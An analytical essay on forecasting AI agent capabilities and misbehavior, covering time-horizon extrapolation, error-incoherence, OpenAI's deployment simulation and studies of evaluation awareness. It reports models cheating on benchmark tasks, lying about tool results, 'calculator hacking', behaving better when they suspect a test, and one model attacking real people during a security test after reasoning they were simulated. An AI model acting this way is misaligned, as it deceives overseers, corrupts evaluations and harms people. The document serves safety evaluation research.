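Some forecasts for 2025 and early 2026 were too high. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from earlier models and predicted that the best agents would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified by early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at that point, scored about 81%. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on the same benchmark by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%, as a commenter noted in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025). These misses of six to ten percentage points are not large over that period, and both forecasts were right that scores would keep rising quickly.

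In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he had thought larger training runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt had called this fast scenario only plausible, so the result counts mildly against it. He also notes that the horizon's doubling time fell from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

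Forecasts made after that were more often too low. On January 14, 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. This forecast assumed some acceleration, since the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was too wide to be strong evidence by itself, so Cotra gave more weight to the 19 software tasks estimated at more than 8 hours, of which the model solved 14 at least once and 4 reliably.

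In October, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, underestimated progress by more than AI experts did, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had been more optimistic than most about progress, but he still predicted that models would score only 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

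*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expected the slowdown once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow faster than the rest. By November 2026 there was no sign of a slowdown at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a METR assessment which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That assessment used a combined index of many benchmarks instead of time horizons, and the predicted slowdown could still come in 2027.

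According to the same assessment, most of the acceleration probably came from AI systems doing AI research. Extrapolating a straight line from past releases means assuming that whatever produced them will continue at a similar rate. If each generation helps build the next, the slope depends on the quantity the forecaster is trying to predict, and errors in either direction could compound.

These examples are not a random sample, and people are more likely to write about a forecast that went badly wrong. Still, they suggest that extrapolation is useful up to about a year ahead if the forecaster can accept a two- to threefold error in the time horizon. Most of the bigger misses came from assuming that an old rate of progress would continue.

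### Forecasting models that outgrow the tests

Extrapolations are hard to check once models can do nearly every task in the suite. When METR measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR could not produce a reliable horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. By comparison, the choice of curve changed Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of about 1.5.

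The same month, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, with some support from information Anthropic shared. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 in September relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own. This may be the best use of limited time, but the trend is now part of the evidence for judging new models, so an "on trend" verdict based partly on it can't count as independent confirmation of the trend.

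METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) concluded that capabilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Some of the new tasks require judgment and have no automatic test of success. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

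So agents are improving on such tasks too, but we can't infer how fast from the software trend. Fitting a success curve takes hundreds of scored runs, and for these tasks a person has to read and judge each result. The shop's week-long rewrite would probably include some decisions of this kind, such as which features customers still need, so even an accurate software horizon might overestimate the agent's chances.

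### Consistent and inconsistent failures

A success curve gives the share of runs that fail, but not what happens in them. An agent might fail the delivery-date bug in the same way every time, or in a new way on each attempt. The split into bias and variance that Hägele and colleagues use in *The Hot Mess of AI* measures this difference:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average result over many runs on the same task, and variance is how much individual runs differ from that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 when the model makes the same errors in every run and 1 when the errors cancel out on average.

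For coding agents, they record which hidden tests each run passes. If a run passes a given test with probability q, the average result is q and the target is 1, so

bias² = (1 − q)², variance = q(1 − q), error = 1 − q.

Suppose the delivery-date bug has ten hidden tests. Agent A always fails the two tests for time zones east of Greenwich and passes the rest. Agent B also fails two tests in every run, but a different random pair each time, so q is 0.8 for every test. Both agents pass 80% of the tests and neither ever fixes the bug completely, so their success curves would be identical. But A's error-incoherence is 0 and B's is 0.8. The shop could repair A's patches by adding one instruction about time zones. For B, it might combine the good parts of several attempts.

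Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to questions in science and general knowledge, coding tasks from SWE-bench, and multiple-choice questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. They also trained small transformers to imitate an optimization procedure step by step. In all these settings, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. For safety questions without answer options, the researchers measured how much the responses varied in meaning, and this variation also increased with the length of reasoning.

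Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because longer runs were less consistent even among runs of the same task. But length may not cause the inconsistency, since an unusual wrong turn early in a run could both lengthen it and produce an odd result.

The effect of model size was less clear. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or less consistent, but that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their frontier models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which are now several generations old, so their prediction is also an extrapolation across model generations, based on fewer models than METR used.

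The measure also has problems as a sign of what an agent is trying to do. On a single pass-or-fail test with pass rate q, variance divided by error is q(1 − q)/(1 − q) = q. A test that the agent never passes therefore adds only bias, even if the agent makes a different mistake each time. Bias includes inability as well as any wrong goal, so an agent whose 30 attempts to fix a bug fail in unrelated ways can look perfectly consistent. It would help to measure more than the test results, as the researchers did with the text of the safety answers.

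Error-incoherence is also a proportion, variance's share of total error, so it can rise while behavior becomes steadier. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, error-incoherence rises from 25% to 50% even though the variance has halved. The amount of variance matters more than its share for forecasting a single run.

An inconsistent error can still be harmful. If the agent deletes the customer database in one run out of 10,000 for no repeatable reason, nearly all of that error is variance, but the database is still lost. The distinction matters more for testing, because repeated runs on a few bug reports will eventually reveal a random failure but may miss one that only a particular kind of report triggers.

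### What the agent does when it fails

Suppose this year's agent has a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and next year's has a horizon of 16 hours. Using METR's formula with β = 1, success on a two-hour bug would rise from 50% to 89%. If one failed run in 1,000 deletes the database in both years, deletions on such bugs would fall from one run in 2,000 to one in 9,000. But if the newer agent has more permissions and one in 100 of its failures deletes the database, deletions would rise to one run in 900, even though the agent fixes far more bugs. Choosing between these forecasts requires knowing how often failures delete the database, which time horizons don't measure. Deletions can also happen in successful runs.

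The shop may also give the better agent longer jobs. By definition, the new agent fails half the time on 16-hour tasks, as the old one did on 2-hour tasks. Each failed run now involves eight times as much work, with more files changed and more chances to touch something important, and someone has to find out what went wrong.

METR learned about such failures by reading what the agents had done. Mythos 5 sometimes misinterpreted subtle instructions on difficult tasks, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. The shop could use that information to write clearer instructions or to check the agent's plan before work starts. The information would be just as useful if the model's time horizon were twice as long. To predict how often a new model will misbehave with real users, developers need data on the behavior itself.

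## Pre-release forecasts compared with behavior after release

OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by running it on records of how people used earlier models, then checks the forecasts after release. Williams and colleagues did this for models in the GPT-5 series. Some of their forecasts were close and others were badly wrong. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

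### Replaying real conversations

The method, called deployment simulation, has four steps:

1. Cut off conversations with the old model at randomly chosen user messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
2. Run an automated audit that searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior nobody has listed yet.
3. Freeze the list of behaviors and the instructions for a language model that grades the replies. The share of replies showing a behavior is the forecast for that behavior.
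4. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The replay stops after one reply because nobody knows what the user would have written next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. It excluded business accounts, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and conversations with attached files, so its main results are about chat. The researchers tracked 20 categories of behavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

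Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it can hide the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all invented facts in both sets of replies, the forecast will look accurate even though both measured rates are half the true rate.

### Predicting whether a behavior becomes more common

OpenAI already had a test for disallowed content, made of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this test with deployment simulation on categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%). In three of the six cases they missed, the difficult prompts produced no extremist content from either model, so they gave no direction. When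 categories that the difficult prompts don't cover are included, the simulation was right 84% of the time for changes of this size.

For smaller changes, the simulation was no better than the difficult prompts. It was right in 8 of 14 cases, and they were right in 9. Across changes of any size, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. An evaluator can't know before release which changes will be large, so the simulation's 92% accuracy on large changes overstates how far they can trust a forecast that hate speech, say, will increase. Nine of the 13 large changes also came from earlier releases that the researchers studied in retrospect. On the other four, from GPT-5.4, the simulation was right every time and the difficult prompts twice.

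### Assuming that nothing changes

Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of category and release. Much of this correlation arises because some behaviors are far more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that copies GPT-5.2's rates.

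OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, with errors roughly ten times larger in the worst cases. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 would also have given a median error of about a factor of 1.5, and a worst error of about a factor of 5. The table gives incidents per 100,000 replies for some of the categories.

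| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

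The simulation was closer than the old rate in the first four rows and further away in the last three. For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p against the observed rate r with

−[r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p)],

where lower is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The test of whether it beat the old rates gave p = 0.66, which is no evidence that it did.

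Common behaviors dominate this score. The difference between the two methods on fabricated facts counted about 70 times as much as the difference on extremism. The simulation's success in predicting lying about tools and its failure in predicting fabricated facts almost canceled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference between the methods.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. Selecting those categories puts the old rates at a disadvantage, because a forecast of no change is always wrong there by at least a factor of 1.5. But evaluators most need warning of large changes, and the old rates can never provide it.

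The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the old rates look like a worse forecast. Correcting the error raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

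The comparison with difficult prompts gave a final p-value of 0.047, but the team had made another correction after seeing the outcomes and doesn't treat the result as confirmation. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, gave p = 0.13.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues knew of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT conversations from these releases. Their audit detected calculator hacking when they replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, so a replay can reveal behavior that the old model didn't have. This is encouraging, but it is a single case of a fairly common behavior, and they ran the audit after the fact.

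The method was much worse at predicting how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. Its forecast was about 85% below GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate was more than triple GPT-5.2's.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kinds of misbehavior. If it catches every kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, this rules out new kinds with rates above about 3 per 100,000. The evidence for that sensitivity again comes mainly from calculator hacking. For behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to give a usable estimate, and the bounds on unseen events discussed earlier apply.

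### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the replay differs technically from the real product, or because people write different things to the new model than they wrote to the old one. Williams and colleagues separated the two after release by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let A be the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, B the rate in this second replay, and C the real rate. Then

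A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

A/B is the prefix error, because the two runs use the same model and replay system and differ only in their conversations. B/C is the environment error, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same but the system around them differs. These errors can cancel. If A is 20, B is 10 and C is 20, both errors are twofold but in opposite directions, so the forecast is exactly right by luck.

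The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was about 21-fold, so the environment error must have been at least eightfold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the real product's. They have since fixed this.

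A developer can look for errors of this kind before release by replaying the old model's conversations with the old model itself. Each behavior should appear in the replay at the same rate as it did with real users. If calculator hacking appears an eighth as often, the forecast for the new model is probably too low as well. This check works only if the replay distorts both models' behavior in a similar way.

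Prefix error may be harder to remove. Rates vary over time even when the model stays the same, and for the median category this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt during a deployment may explain part of it. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, but that wouldn't help with the distribution shift that occurs when a new tool leads people to make requests nobody made before.

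### Simulated tool results for coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. When the shop's agent runs a test, the result depends on the state of files, databases and network services at that moment, and a developer can rarely restore all of it. Letting an unreleased agent work on the live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had a language model supply the tool results instead. They took about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4, and had the newer GPT-5.5 redo the last turn, meaning everything the agent does after the user's final message. GPT-5.4 simulated the tools, with four aids:

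- the original run, so that a repeated command could get its original result;
- a copy of the code from that time, in which the simulator could execute commands that needed no outside systems;
- a searchable database of earlier commands and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, they showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the real and simulated versions of a last turn and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A stronger judge might still find differences.

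In a second check, more relevant to forecasting, GPT-5.4 redid its own last turns with simulated tools. Its rates of misbehavior were roughly within the error bars of the real ones, which suggests that simulating the tools introduced little error. GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The study gives these rates as forecasts for GPT-5.5 but doesn't compare them with what GPT-5.5 did once employees were using it.

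### From one turn to a whole run

A last turn can contain many commands, but everything before it comes from the old agent, including files and mistakes. Suppose the shop's new agent tends to put the live database's address into its test settings at step 5, and its cleanup script deletes that database at step 90. If the replay starts at step 80 of an old agent's run, the settings contain the address of a disposable copy. The new agent runs the same cleanup script but deletes only the copy, so the forecast shows no harm.

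Starting the replay at step 1 would give the new agent a chance to make its own mistake, but the simulator would have to produce 90 results in a row that are consistent with one another. The original run would soon be of little use. Williams and colleagues found that it helps less when the new model takes a different path, and even two runs of the same agent usually diverge almost immediately.

The judge's score also measures whether results look real, not whether they are correct. "All tests passed" and "2 tests failed" are both ordinary output, and neither shows what the shop's tests would have returned. The score would hardly change if the simulator never showed a rare event such as a deletion.

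So the 49.5% doesn't validate forecasts over hundreds of new steps. A developer could test such forecasts the same way as the chat forecasts, by simulating whole runs, freezing the predicted rates and comparing them with the rates in whole runs after release. OpenAI's finding that extra turns added little isn't conclusive, because it came from preliminary experiments and the main study was about chat.

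### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside evaluators can't replay a company's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tries the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their chats published.

The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with rates from real use. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rates. Williams and colleagues compared predictions from WildChat and from recent private data for three of the models. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the private data. Predictions from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models misbehaved less 64% of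 the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The WildChat replays also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the one in real use.

An outside evaluator usually can't see a model's hidden reasoning. Without that reasoning, the average forecast error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. It is hard to tell from a confident answer alone that the model had doubts.

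Forecasts from WildChat were much less accurate for agent-related behavior, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in six such categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 for a group of eight categories that includes all six, so the exact size of the gap is unclear. Still, one would expect a gap, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages. Someone evaluating the shop's agent would learn little about step 90 of a bug fix from such short conversations.

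### Comparisons across laboratories

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, but they could not carry out the method's last step because each company's data on real use are private. They compared their ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations. The two rankings had 11 models in common and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

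This agreement is surprising because WildChat consists mostly of everyday chat, while Petri's scenarios are about serious dangers such as deception and resistance to oversight. Both tests may measure a general tendency toward safe behavior. Sheahan and Carroll also consider a less reassuring explanation, which is that ordinary faults such as made-up facts determine much of Petri's overall score. An OpenAI model graded the WildChat replies, which could favor OpenAI's models. Whatever the explanation, agreement between the two tests doesn't show that either one predicts how often a model misbehaves with real users.

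Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts of rare behavior against larger sets of test queries, not against a released model. Williams and colleagues propose that developers publish forecasts in the system cards for new models and later report how accurate those forecasts were. If several companies did this, outsiders could judge whose forecasts to trust.

### Whether models recognize a test

Evaluation awareness can also make a forecast wrong. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 by showing complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's reasoning separately for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any thoughts about who might be overseeing it.

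| Sign of evaluation awareness | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

In the replayed conversations, the separate copy suspected a test 5.1% of the time, about as often as in real ones. The other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates. Conventional tests are easy to recognize from their format, such as an exam question or a request for a file called solution.py. Replays avoid these clues because real people wrote the messages.

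The rates near 100% don't mean that GPT-5.2 suspected a test in every run, because a model can recognize a test when asked without having thought about it while working. The events that make a model suspect a test may also be more common in agents' work than in chat. One reply in a forum discussion of Williams and colleagues' study said that models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. Both happen often in long coding runs, whether or not anyone is testing the agent.

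Government evaluators have begun to measure this too. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They tested whether the models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell such scenarios from real use. Their organization, the UK AI Security Institute, reported on newer models in December 2026. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This does not necessarily mean that the model concluded it was being evaluated. Estimating how far this biases a forecast would also require the same rate from real use.

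The Institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. This matters for deployment simulation because its graders read the model's reasoning to detect deception. If a future model stops stating its uncertainty in that reasoning, the graders could miss concealed uncertainty both before and after release, so the forecast would still appear accurate.

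### How awareness changes behavior

To correct for evaluation awareness, an evaluator needs to know how much it changes the model's behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

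Suppose a model misbehaves at rate a when it believes it is in a test and at rate b otherwise, and that it believes this in a share s of runs. Its overall rate is then

s·a + (1 − s)·b.

With a = 7% and b = 34%, the rate would be about 8% in a test that the model recognizes 96% of the time. If the model suspected a test in only 5% of its real work, the rate there would be about 33%, four times as high. A developer can't estimate a and b by sorting runs by whether the model mentioned a test, because the odd situations that make the model suspicious may also affect its behavior directly. Changing one line of the prompt, as peralice did, avoids that problem.

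Published safety reports don't always contain these numbers. Anthropic uses interpretability tools to look for signs that a model made a choice partly because it believed it was being tested. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But it published little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

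A model that wrongly believes it is in a test may also do things in real use that it would otherwise avoid. During a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the test by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasoned that it was in a simulation.
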